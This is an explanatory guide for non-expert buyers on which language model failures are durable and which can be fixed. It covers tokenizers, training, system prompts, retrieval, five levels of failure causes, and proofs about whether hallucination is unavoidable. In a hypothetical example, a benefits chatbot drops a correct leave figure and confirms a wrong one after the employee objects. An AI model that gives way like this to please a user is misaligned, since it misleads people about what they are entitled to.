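# Which AI model failures will last and which can be fixed: a guide for non-expert decision makers

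## What goes into a language model product, and where can a failure arise?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. A few companies train the large models, and many others build them into products such as chatbots, search assistants and tools that summarise contracts. Products from different vendors fail in some of the same ways. They give false answers in confident language, agree too readily with the user, miscount, and overstate or understate how likely their answers are to be right.

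A failure lasts only as long as its cause, so whether it will go away depends on where it comes from. A language model product has many parts, which different companies make at different times. Changing one part may take an afternoon, while changing another would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The product builder is the company that builds software around the model, and the buyer is the organisation that pays for the product and is responsible for its use. One company can fill two of these roles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, the system that OpenAI assembled from several models, a chat interface, web access and other components.

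For example, an employer with a few thousand staff might buy a benefits chatbot from a human-resources software firm, which rents access to a developer's model. A rarely used clause deep in the staff handbook gives employees who adopt a child from abroad ten extra working days of paid leave for travel. An employee asks the chatbot, "Do I get paid time off to travel for an overseas adoption, and how much?"

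### What the developer makes

Before the question reaches the model, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, chunks of text that are often parts of words, and replaces each with a number. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token in English averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The tokenizer tends to keep common words whole and split rare ones. *The difference between tokens and words* (Cook, 2025) gives the examples of "trumpet", which is a single token, and "flugelhorn", which splits into "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn". In the employee's question, "travel" is probably one token, while a handbook reference such as "ADL-0077" would be split into several. The model works with the numbers, so its input does not include the letters inside a token.

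Only the developer can change the tokenizer, and it normally does so when training a new model, because everything the model learns depends on the numbers the tokenizer assigns to text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 has a new tokenizer that produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text than the one in its older models. Developers charge by the token, so a buyer may first notice such a change as a larger bill.

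The numbers then pass through the network, a fixed stack of layers of simple calculations. Each layer takes the output of the layer below, mixes in information from other parts of the text, and passes a more abstract version to the layer above. The top layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. Each run through the stack, called a pass, yields one token, which the software adds to the text before running the stack again for the next. The stack has the same number of layers whether the question is when payday falls or how three leave rules interact. The developer picks that number before training, and changing it generally means training a new model.

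Training adjusts the strength of the connections in the network. Engineers call these strengths weights, and a large model has billions of them. The weights don't change while employees chat, so an employee who corrects the chatbot does not alter the weights it later uses with other people.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of existing text, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more probable, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given the employee's question, a base model might produce a second question, as if continuing a list of frequently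 asked questions.

The employer's handbook is private, so it was almost certainly not in the training text, though many other employers' handbooks probably were. The weights therefore reflect what such clauses usually look like but contain nothing about this one. Training text can also be out of date on public information. Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so its training text would not cover a change made that June to a tax rule on adoption benefits.

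Only the developer can redo pretraining, and it costs far too much to do just to correct one answer about adoption leave. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and even that understates the total, because developers also spend heavily on experiments to find a good recipe. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. Budgets have grown since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even for a much smaller, fully public model, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost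 of computing at $2.75 million.

Post-training makes the base model behave like an assistant. The developer may train it on written examples of good answers. The developer may also have people compare and rate answers, then train the model to give more of the kind they rate highly. When a computer can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, the developer can reward the model for correct answers. With each method, the model learns to do whatever the score measures. A rater who has never read this employer's handbook can judge whether an answer about adoption leave is clear and kind, but not whether ten days is right.

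Post-training can turn one base model into quite different products. Ettinger and colleagues used the same Olmo 3 base to make a "Think" version that reasons at length before it answers and an "Instruct" version that replies directly. Post-training the larger Think model took about 9 days, compared with about 47 for pretraining.

A product builder that rents a model can retrain it only in limited ways. But some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and further training of a small model of this kind is cheap. The runs in *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), on an open model with 7 billion weights, cost between $193 and $215. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists a cost of about $4,500 for DeepScaleR, another openly available model. For a benefits chatbot, the staff time to prepare and check training examples would probably cost more than the computing.

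Post-training also teaches many current models to write out intermediate reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token of those steps goes back in as input and gets one pass. A model that first writes down the clause, the employee's situation and the relevant dates therefore has hundreds of passes in which to arrive at "ten", instead of the very few it would have if it answered at once.

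Users often do not see this reasoning text. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, it can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which OpenAI hides but bills as output. At $20 per million output tokens, the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's *Pricing*, 2,000 tokens of reasoning add 4 cents to a question and 20,000 add 40 cents. The developer trains the model to reason, and the product builder decides, within limits, how much reasoning to pay for.

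### What the product builder adds

Each pass produces a list of probabilities, and the software then draws one token at random, favouring the likelier ones. Suppose that after "you are entitled to" the model gives "ten" a probability of 60% and "five" a probability of 30%. About three in ten employees who ask the question would then read "five". A setting called temperature, which is free to change, turns this randomness up or down. Turning it down makes answers more repeatable, but they can still be wrong. If "five" had been the likelier token, nearly everyone would have read "five" at a low temperature.

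On some leading models, the product builder no longer has this control, and the developer alone decides how the draw works. Anthropic tells builders to leave temperature out of their requests to Claude Fable 5.2. OpenRouter, which gives access to many developers' models, warns that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting without notice.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer, the buyer, or a product builder acting for the buyer places before the user's message. For the benefits chatbot, it might ask for a warm tone, restrict the conversation to benefits, and tell the model to always try to help. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI ranks instructions by their origin, with its own rules first, then those of the company building the product, then the user's. Under the rules OpenAI published in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), the model should obey builders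 and users except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer.

The builder's instructions, called the system prompt, therefore take priority over the employee's. They are also about the easiest part of the product to change. Rewriting a line takes minutes, although checking its effect takes longer. A system prompt of 2,000 tokens costs 0.8 cents per question on Opus 5.5, or about 0.04 cents when Anthropic can reuse a stored copy. A buyer can ask to read the system prompt and to have it changed.

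Retrieval gives the model information it could not have learned in pretraining. As Willison describes it, software searches a set of documents when a question arrives, picks out the passages most likely to be relevant and adds them to the model's input. If the input includes the adoption clause, the model only has to repeat "ten". But the search can miss the clause. If the clause is under "intercountry placement" in the handbook and the employee writes "overseas adoption", the search may return the ordinary parental-leave page instead.

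The product builder sets up the search, but only the buyer, who owns the documents, can make sure they are complete and current. Running costs are low. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, which costs one cent as input to Opus 5.5, and it charges $10 per 1,000 web searches.

The product builder can also choose other software, called tools, for the model to use. The model writes a request, such as a sum or a short program, the tool carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input. Anthropic gives each organisation 1,550 free hours a month for running programs the model writes and charges 5 cents an hour after that.

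Among the remaining settings, reasoning effort matters most here because it affects how much written-out reasoning the model produces. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every level. The company's guide lists customer-support chat, which would include a benefits chatbot, among the uses for "low". Low effort reduces the amount of reasoning but can also make the model less thorough. Anthropic's *Effort* warns that in long and complex set-ups, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check at low effort.

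The product builder sets the level and may or may not let the buyer choose it. Defaults can also change between models. A request that doesn't specify a level runs at "high" on Claude Opus 5 and at "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5, so a builder who relies on the default and switches to the newer model changes both the model and the level.

### Four failures in one conversation

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. An invented figure reads exactly like a real one, so readers cannot spot it from the wording alone. Suppose the benefits chatbot's search misses the relevant clause and the chatbot answers, "Yes, you are entitled to five days of paid adoption travel leave." If other employers tend to offer five days, the figure comes from pretraining. Retrieval contributed to the error by returning the wrong page, as did any post-training or system prompt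 that favoured answering over abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. The easiest fix to try is a line in the system prompt telling the model to refer the employee to the benefits office whenever the search finds no relevant passage, though the model may not always follow it.

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It ranges from flattery to abandoning a correct answer as soon as someone objects. Suppose this time that retrieval works and the chatbot answers "ten days". The employee replies, "My manager told me fifteen, and I've already booked the flights." The chatbot apologises and confirms fifteen. The clause is still in its input, so missing information cannot explain the reversal. The sycophancy probably comes from post-training, if raters scored agreeable answers higher, and an instruction in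 the system prompt to be warm may add to it.

Miscounting is giving the wrong number for something that a reader could count in the input text, such as letters, words or entries in a list. Suppose the employee pastes in 23 dates of leave taken so far this year and asks how many days that makes, and the chatbot answers 21. The tokenizer has cut each date into several pieces, so the model does not receive one token per date. At low effort, the model may also produce a total in a handful of passes without working through the list. Higher effort gives it more passes, while a counting tool does the counting instead of the model. Either option costs about a cent per question.

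Poor calibration is a mismatch between how sure a model is and how often it is right. For example, only half of the answers it rates as 95% certain might be correct. The benefits chatbot may make almost no errors about annual leave but get rarely used rules wrong half the time, and still answer the adoption question just as confidently. The employee cannot tell from the wording which answer is reliable. The first place to look for the cause is post-training, which shapes how a model words its answers. A system prompt that demands "clear, confident answers" would make the problem worse. A product builder can help without changing the model by showing the handbook passage beside each answer, or a notice that the search found none.

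## What makes a limitation durable?

An employer's benefits chatbot cannot learn the company's adoption leave policy from training alone, and a larger model would do no better. This limitation will last unless someone gives the model the employee handbook.

A durable limitation is a failure that lasts as long as a specified condition stays the same, such as the architecture (the design of the network), the training objective or the requirement that the model answer every question. The claim "language models will always make things up" doesn't specify a condition, so nobody can check it. It may be true of one product and false of another that uses the same model.

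Any failure disappears if one changes enough. A chatbot that answered every question with "ask the benefits office" would never state a false figure, but nobody would buy it. A buyer therefore needs to know whether someone can fix the failure within the life of the contract, at a bearable cost, and still deliver a product worth having.

### Five levels

The causes of a failure fall into five levels, which differ in what would have to change.

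| Level | What stays fixed | Example | What would remove the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No computer could do it | The question, the information supplied and the demand for an answer | Deciding, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running | Abstention, or more information if that is what is missing |
| 2. This architecture cannot do it in a single pass | The number of layers and the number of passes | Totalling a long list without writing down any steps | Written-out reasoning, a tool or a new design |
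| 3. The training objective pushes against it | Learning by predicting likely text | Giving the leave figure that most employers offer | Post-training or retrieval |
| 4. Rewards and benchmarks pay for the failure | The scoring rule | Guessing when "I don't know" earns nothing | A different scoring rule |
| 5. A product setting causes it | The system prompt, effort level or search | Inventing a figure because the system prompt demands an answer | Changing the setting |

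A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for comparing models. Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". If the benchmark also took away half a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.35 points on average, so saying "I don't know" would score better even though the model's architecture hadn't changed.

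Most failures, like the invented figure of five days, have causes at more than one level. Correcting the search may be enough to stop that error, even though the other causes remain.

*Generative AI for Research* (Shock, 2026), a postgraduate course at the University of Cape Town, uses a simpler scheme with three classes: patched, reduced but persistent, and structural. AI tools, mainly Anthropic's Claude, helped to produce the course pages, and the scheme is more a teaching aid than a research finding. The scheme puts hallucination in two of the three classes, which probably reflects a real difficulty, since the term covers too many different failures to classify as one. A false answer about whether a program will ever stop, a guess that a scoring rule encouraged, and a leave figure invented after a failed search are all hallucinations, but they have different remedies. A description that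 includes the conditions, such as "invents a figure when the search finds no clause", is more useful to a buyer.

### Five diagnostic questions

These questions help to place a failure at a level, though each can mislead.

1. Do models of similar architecture differ widely? If one model invents answers to 20% of questions and another of much the same design to 60%, the shared design cannot explain the gap. Training, size or settings must. The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 allow a fairly clean comparison, because they share a base model. Commercial products are murkier, since developers rarely publish full designs and one product may be searching the web while the other is not. And if every model fails equally, the cause may still be a training practice that all the developers share.

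2. Do successive releases differ? A failure that shrinks from one release to the next depends on something the developer is changing. But a new release changes many things at once, including defaults such as the effort level. Scores can also rise through contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. A failure that hasn't moved for three releases may only be one that the developer has not worked on.

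3. Is the right information already inside the model? One test is to ask the same question in several wordings, in fresh conversations and without hints. If the model answers correctly until a user objects, it has the information, and the cause is more likely to be post-training than missing knowledge. If no wording produces the right answer, the remedy is more likely to be retrieval or further training. Lucky guesses can confuse this test. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing is right a quarter of the time.

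4. Does a tool, an extra step or an instruction remove the failure? If the chatbot totals 23 dates correctly with a counting tool, the limit applied only to the model working without one. A demonstration can flatter the product, however, because the model also has to call the tool on an ordinary day. An instruction may exchange one failure for another: a chatbot with orders to abstain when unsure may stop answering questions it used to get right. When an instruction fails, that proves little, since a better one might work.

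5. What does removing the failure cost? The cost includes money, delay and lost answers. The 36-cent gap between short and long reasoning on Claude Opus 5.5 comes to $36,000 a month for a service that handles 100,000 questions. A failure can therefore last for commercial reasons long after engineers know the remedy. If the remedy is cheap and the failure persists anyway, a scoring rule or a setting probably favours it. Prices fall, though, and a vendor's quotation may omit costs that land on employees, such as waiting for an answer or chasing the benefits office.

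### How to read an impossibility proof

Vendors and critics sometimes cite mathematical proofs that language models must fail. A reader without mathematical training can still ask whether the proof applies to a few inputs or most of them, how often the failure would occur, what the proof assumes, and whether the model could avoid the failure by declining to answer or using a tool.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) offers several proofs that hallucination is inevitable in large language models (LLMs). The most general uses a technique called diagonalization. It starts with a list of models and a list of inputs. It then defines the "correct" answer to input 1 as something other than what model 1 produces, the correct answer to input 2 as something other than what model 2 produces, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at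 least one input.

This proof is valid, but it guarantees only one error per model, on a question whose answer the mathematician chose to make that model wrong. It gives no reason to expect errors on questions about adoption leave. It also covers only the models on its list. A computer can calculate all the "correct" answers in the proof, so a program that is not on the list could get every one right. And the proof treats any mismatch as a hallucination, so a model that replies "I don't know" could count as hallucinating.

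Mohsin and colleagues also argue that each model fails on infinitely many inputs, but their written proof contains a slip. It chooses which model to contradict at input number *k* with the formula *k* mod (*k* + 1), the remainder after dividing *k* by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so each model is contradicted only once. A schedule that kept returning to every model would repair the argument. Even with that repair, infinitely many failures can be a tiny share of all inputs. There are infinitely many powers of ten, for example, but only seven among the first million whole numbers. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, calls such results "existence proofs" because they do not quantify how much failure to expect on a given task.

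The halting problem is a more concrete case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a model got only a finite number of these questions wrong. An engineer could add a table of the right answers to those questions, and the combination would always be right, which Turing showed is impossible. So a model that must answer yes or no will get infinitely many of these questions wrong. A model that may say "I can't tell" can avoid false answers. Giving the model a tool doesn't remove the limit, because the tool is also a program, although running a program settles many individual cases. Mohsin and colleagues point out that people do ask whether a loop in their code will terminate, but a theorem about all possible programs does not show that the loops in payroll software are among the hard ones.

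The paper's argument about arbitrary facts is closer to a buyer's concerns. It covers a large set of yes-or-no facts, each decided by a coin toss. No pattern connects them, so a model has to memorise each one from examples. By the paper's formula, the number of examples required grows slightly faster than the number of facts, and it at least quadruples when the tolerated error rate halves. Leave entitlements in one employer's handbook are a bit like these facts. But the theorem covers a model that answers from what it learned in training, so it doesn't apply when the model can look up the handbook's text through retrieval. The paper stresses that retrieval has its own weaknesses, including limited room in the model's input and errors in ranking the passages.

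### The reliability ceiling

Majumdar starts from the task instead of a list of models, and the result is easier to use. The reliability ceiling is the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can remove, or *R\** = *I*(*X*;*Y*) / *H*(*Y*). *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output *Y* before anyone sees the input *X*, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is how much the input reduces that uncertainty.

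Suppose the leave entitlement could be any of eight equally likely figures. It takes three yes-or-no questions to identify one of eight, so the uncertainty is three bits. If the employee's message always narrows the choice to two figures, it supplies two of the three bits, and the ceiling is two-thirds. The best possible guess would then be right half the time, so the ceiling is not a percentage of correct answers.

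The proof relies on the fact that processing an input can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. It therefore applies to models of every architecture and size. Of the five levels, this limitation belongs to the one where no computer could do better with that input. The limitation holds only while the input stays the same, and a buyer can often change the input.

Majumdar splits the distance between a task's ceiling and a perfect score into two parts, a resolvable gap and a subjective gap. More context can close the resolvable gap, but the subjective gap stays because the right output depends on taste or judgement. Arithmetic and fully specified code have neither gap. Factual questions and medical diagnosis have a resolvable gap, which documents or further tests can in principle close. Creative writing and open-ended advice have a subjective gap. For the adoption question, adding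 the clause raises the ceiling to 1. If the employee instead asks how best to break the news to a difficult manager, no document will settle the answer.

A model can fall short of a ceiling of 1. The chatbot got the total of 23 leave dates wrong even though the input fully determines it. When the ceiling is low, a model can still avoid saying false things by abstaining or, where the answer is a matter of taste, by giving one of several acceptable answers.

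Longer answers are also more likely to go wrong. If every token has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the answer unacceptably off course, a 1,000-token answer stays acceptable at most about 37% of the time. This calculation assumes that later text never repairs an earlier error. Majumdar shows that checking for errors and correcting them along the way slows the decline. Such checks work better for code, where many errors can be found by looking at one part, than for poetry, where quality depends on the whole.

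The supporting evidence is modest. Majumdar grouped benchmarks by type of task and found that the best scores on most writing tests had levelled off well below the maximum, while the mathematics scores that had levelled off were close to perfect. This matches the theory's prediction, but scores on a poorly designed writing test could level off in the same way.

### Proofs that depended on an assumption

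Some published limits have the form "if A is true, then B is impossible", where A is an assumption nobody has proved. In October 2026, two assumptions that were often used as A turned out to be false.

Both concern a kind of puzzle with *n* on/off switches and a list of rules about them. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Each additional switch doubles the number of settings. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was that, when each rule involves three switches, the worst-case time must grow exponentially with *n*. The strong version (SETH) was that, as rules involve more switches, no method does substantially better than trying every setting. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that refutes both, with a computer-checked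 proof, and that Anthropic released its own refutation. A simpler refutation followed within about a month, according to *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026).

Several proofs of limits on transformers had assumed SETH. The transformer is the architecture behind most current language models, and its central step, attention, compares each token with the others. Doubling the length of a document therefore roughly quadruples the comparisons. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proved that no method could avoid this growth, even by only approximating attention, unless SETH was false. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) used SETH to show that faster architectures could not perform certain document-comparison tasks. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) showed that no method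 can compute a whole stack of attention layers substantially faster than the straightforward one if either SETH or a related assumption, the 3-OV hypothesis, is true.

The SETH-based arguments no longer rule anything out, but their conclusions could still be true, since, as Computational Complexity points out, the fall of the two hypotheses does not make their implications false. The 3-OV hypothesis follows from SETH, so there is now one less reason to believe it, but it could hold without SETH. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* also contains a bound that does not depend on SETH, for a restricted type of calculation.

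Nothing changes yet for a buyer. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every setting on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 switches and rules. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a puzzle that large. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat the solvers engineers already use. In any case, these limits on attention concern speed, which affects the cost of processing a long contract, and they never implied that a model must state falsehoods about it.

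Other limits on transformers do not depend on SETH. *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) distinguishes results like those of Keles and colleagues from work on how much information a transformer can pass between its parts, or on what circuits of a given depth can compute. Results about circuits can rest on other unproved assumptions, so each needs checking. One limit that requires no such assumption concerns Match3, a problem about triples of numbers in a list. A transformer with a single layer cannot solve it unless the layer is very wide or has many attention units working side by side. The proof covers only single-layer transformers, and commercial models have many layers.

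The disproved assumptions had rested partly on experience. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote in about 2024 that one reason to believe them was that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, though he added that this was not mathematical evidence. His draft is reproduced in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). In the same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved two of his other favourite assumptions by giving slightly faster methods for two standard problems. For 3SUM, which asks whether three numbers in a list add up to zero, the number of steps fell from about *n*² to *n*^1.9992. On a list of a million numbers, that would save about 1% of the steps, ignoring overheads. Gasarch suggests assuming instead that no method beats *n*^1.5, at least until an AI system finds one.

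## Is hallucination mathematically unavoidable?

Several theorems address whether language models must hallucinate. A statistical argument sets a minimum error rate for base models on certain kinds of fact. A computability argument applies to every possible program but doesn't give an error rate. Neither argument rules out a product that never states a falsehood, as long as it may decline to answer.

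### Facts that appear only once in the training text

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) begins with an invented sentence about what someone called Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday. People often post remarks like this, so a model that predicts text well must treat them as likely. But a remark of this kind that the model writes itself will almost certainly be false, because the training text doesn't reveal what most people ate on most days.

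The argument covers only arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch or when their birthday is. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about facts that follow a rule, such as whether 572 is less than 120,523.

The proof assumes conditions that are easy for the model. Everything in the training text is true, each document contains at most one fact, the world never changes, and no user asks a misleading question. The proof also assumes that the model is calibrated, which here means that statements it writes with a given probability appear in real text about that often, on average. Pretraining pushes models towards this because it trains them to match real text.

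How often such a model writes something false depends on how many facts the training text missed. We can estimate this from the share of statements in the text whose fact appears exactly once. Each of those statements would be new to someone who had read all the others, so their share estimates how often the next statement from the same source would be new. The method goes back to Alan Turing.

Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least the share of statements that appear only once in its training data, minus corrections that are usually small. If half of the training data's statements about people's lunches appear only once, the model will make up at least about half of the lunches it describes.

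By the same reasoning, errors are not inevitable for facts that appear more than once in the training data. The title of a published article usually appears in many places, such as the author's CV and several indexes. Invented references must then have some other cause, perhaps that the model is too small to store every title.

More training text does not necessarily lower the minimum hallucination rate. In many kinds of data, the share of items that appear once stays roughly constant as the collection grows, and developers also remove duplicates from their training text. The evidence so far comes from artificial data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that in simulations by Miao and Kearns, hallucination rose and fell with the novelty of the training text, as the theory predicts.

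### Writing a true statement and recognising one

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". It argues that writing a valid answer is at least as hard as recognising one, because writing one requires rejecting all the invalid candidates. It then shows that a base model that is bad at recognising valid statements must also write invalid ones.

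"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a quiz called Is-It-Valid to measure how well a model recognizes valid statements. Half of the quiz items are valid statements from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the quiz. Its answer counts as "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors.

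The main result is an inequality:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong.
- err_iiv is the share of quiz items that the model misjudges.
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of possible errors. When the model is answering questions, |V| is the largest number of valid replies to any question and |E| is the smallest number of wrong ones. The ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
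- δ (delta) is a measure of poor calibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's own output that scores above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

The proof deals separately with the two ways to misjudge an item. The first is accepting an error, which means the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only half of 1/|E| of the quiz, so accepting one adds at least twice as much to the model's output errors as to its quiz errors.

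Now suppose the model rejects a true statement by giving it too little probability. If δ is small, the model still writes low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text. Valid statements can make up only a small part of that output, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

We can apply the inequality to a stranger's birthday. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose the training text always gives a date when it mentions a birthday, but never mentions this person. The base model has no information about the date, so it gives every date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, which is correct for the false half of the quiz and wrong for the true half, so err_iiv is one half. Nothing scores above the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality then gives a minimum error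 rate of about 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

A model that instead always replies "I don't know" to this question never states a false date, so err is zero. All of its output scores above the threshold, while none of the real text does, so δ is 1. The right-hand side of the inequality drops just below zero, so the theorem no longer requires any errors.

Pretraining is unlikely to produce that second model. If δ were large, scaling all the high-scoring probabilities by the same factor would improve the model's text predictions, and pretraining searches for such improvements. A base model therefore learns to say "I don't know" about as often as writers do in its training text, and writers seldom mention a birthday just to say they don't know it.

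The argument does not depend on the transformer or on predicting one token at a time. It also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. For example, nobody without the key can tell the correct decryption of a securely encrypted message from a wrong one, so a calibrated model that attempts decryptions will get nearly all of them wrong.

### An example with 10,000 birthdays

Suppose the training text gives the birthdays of 10,000 people, 2,000 of them once and the other 8,000 six times each. That makes 50,000 training examples. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the number of facts that appear once divided by the number of training examples, which here is 2,000 out of 50,000, or 4%. Dividing by the number of people instead would wrongly give 20%.

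The 4% estimates how often the next mention of a birthday would be about someone new. If the base model writes about birthdays in the same proportions as its training text, about 4% of the birthdays it writes will be for people who don't appear in that text. It guesses those dates and is right once in 365 tries, so about 4% of the birthdays it writes are false.

The model could memorise all 10,000 dates, so it need not get the birthdays of the 2,000 people who appear once wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that does this and guesses only for people missing from its training data. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so no proof could raise the minimum by much. A real model may also forget a birthday it encountered once, which would add to its errors.

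The full theorem subtracts corrections for luck in the sample. With *N* training examples, it holds with at least 99% probability that

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With 50,000 mentions, the term with *N* in it is about 45 percentage points. Subtracting it from 4% leaves less than zero, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate and the 4% is only an estimate. With 100 million mentions and the same 4% singleton rate, that term is only 1.5 points, and the term for wrong dates subtracts another half point. A perfectly calibrated base model would then be wrong about at least 2% of the birthdays it writes.

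### Why the theorem's authors say hallucination is avoidable

Kalai and colleagues write, "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." They give the example of a limited program that doesn't hallucinate. It answers questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a company post about their paper, also says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

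The theorem implies that a model that makes no errors on arbitrary facts must be poorly calibrated, as measured by δ. Post-training can produce such a model because it rewards something other than matching real text. In a talk that shares the paper's title, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala says there is no reason in principle why post-training could not reduce the error rate to zero. In practice, many scoring rules reward guessing, which helps explain why current products still hallucinate.

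But poor calibration helps only when the model answers "I don't know" much more often than that phrase appears in its training text. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) tested very simple models on an artificial set of facts and found that a different kind of miscalibration, caused by a privacy-protecting training method, increased hallucination.

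*Innovation* (2026) derives a related limit for any language model, which ties the hallucination rate to how often the model states facts that are absent from its training text. If false claims far outnumber true ones among the possibilities and the model has no way to tell them apart, most of its new claims will be false. A model can avoid these errors by making no new claims about arbitrary matters, and retrieval lets it repeat a claim from a document instead.

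### The computability argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses diagonalization, the same technique that Mohsin and colleagues use. Diagonalization defines the correct answers so that every model on a list gets at least one wrong.

1. List all the models of some broad class. For each model, include every version that training could produce, after no examples, one example, two examples and so on.
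2. Choose the correct output for each input in turn. For input 1, pick something that version 1 does not produce. For input 2, pick something that neither version 1 nor version 2 produces, and carry on in this way.
3. Version 5 is then wrong on input 5 and on every later input. The same goes for every other version from its own number onwards, so each one is wrong infinitely often.

More training cannot eliminate a model's hallucinations, because the list already includes the version of the model that the extra training would produce. The method of choosing outputs also avoids the mistake in Mohsin and colleagues' proof.

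The list can consist of a single model and its versions, so for any model there is some imaginary world in which it fails. Xu and colleagues apply this result to real products by arguing that their formal world is part of the real one. But like Mohsin and colleagues' proof, this gives no reason to expect errors on the questions people actually ask.

Some of the paper's other examples are less contrived. One is listing every string of a given length that uses only two letters. For strings of 50 letters there are about a million billion, and no existing model could write them all out. This is a real failure, but the paper counts any answer except the full list as a hallucination, even "that list is too long to write".

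Xu and colleagues acknowledge two exceptions to their theorem. The first is a model that refuses every question, because it never gives a wrong answer. If a model answers any question outside its training examples, it will be wrong in some imaginary world. The second is a model that gets information about the right answers from somewhere other than training examples, such as a search engine or a database. The theorem therefore does not cover a benefits chatbot that reads the handbook.

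The paper nevertheless concludes that language models without outside aids or human control cannot be used automatically for safety-critical decisions. That may be sensible advice, but the theorem is weak support for it because it gives no error rate.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that every model can fail on infinitely many inputs, but argue that users ask some questions more often than others. Suppose half of users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3 and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and all later ones wrongly fails on infinitely many questions, but gives a wrong answer to fewer than one user in a million.

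With enough good data, the probability of a hallucination can provably be made as low as anyone likes, whatever the correct answers are. The proof uses a program called the Rote Memorizer, which stores every question in the training data with its answer. It looks up each new question and returns a blank if it finds no match. As the training data grow, users become less likely to ask a question that isn't stored.

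The conditions are demanding. Every stored answer must be acceptable, and users must ask questions in the same proportions as the training data. Knowing in advance how much data is enough also requires some idea of how long the questions will be. For questions of up to 20 characters, using 26 letters and a space, the paper's formula requires more than 10^30 examples (a 1 followed by 30 zeros). Suzuki and colleagues also show that no other method can do much better without assuming something about language or about the answers.

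The result gives developers no practical method, and Suzuki and colleagues do not claim that it does. But it weakens the case for using diagonal proofs to explain why real products fail. The researchers argue that if a product often hallucinates, the cause lies in its data or its algorithms.

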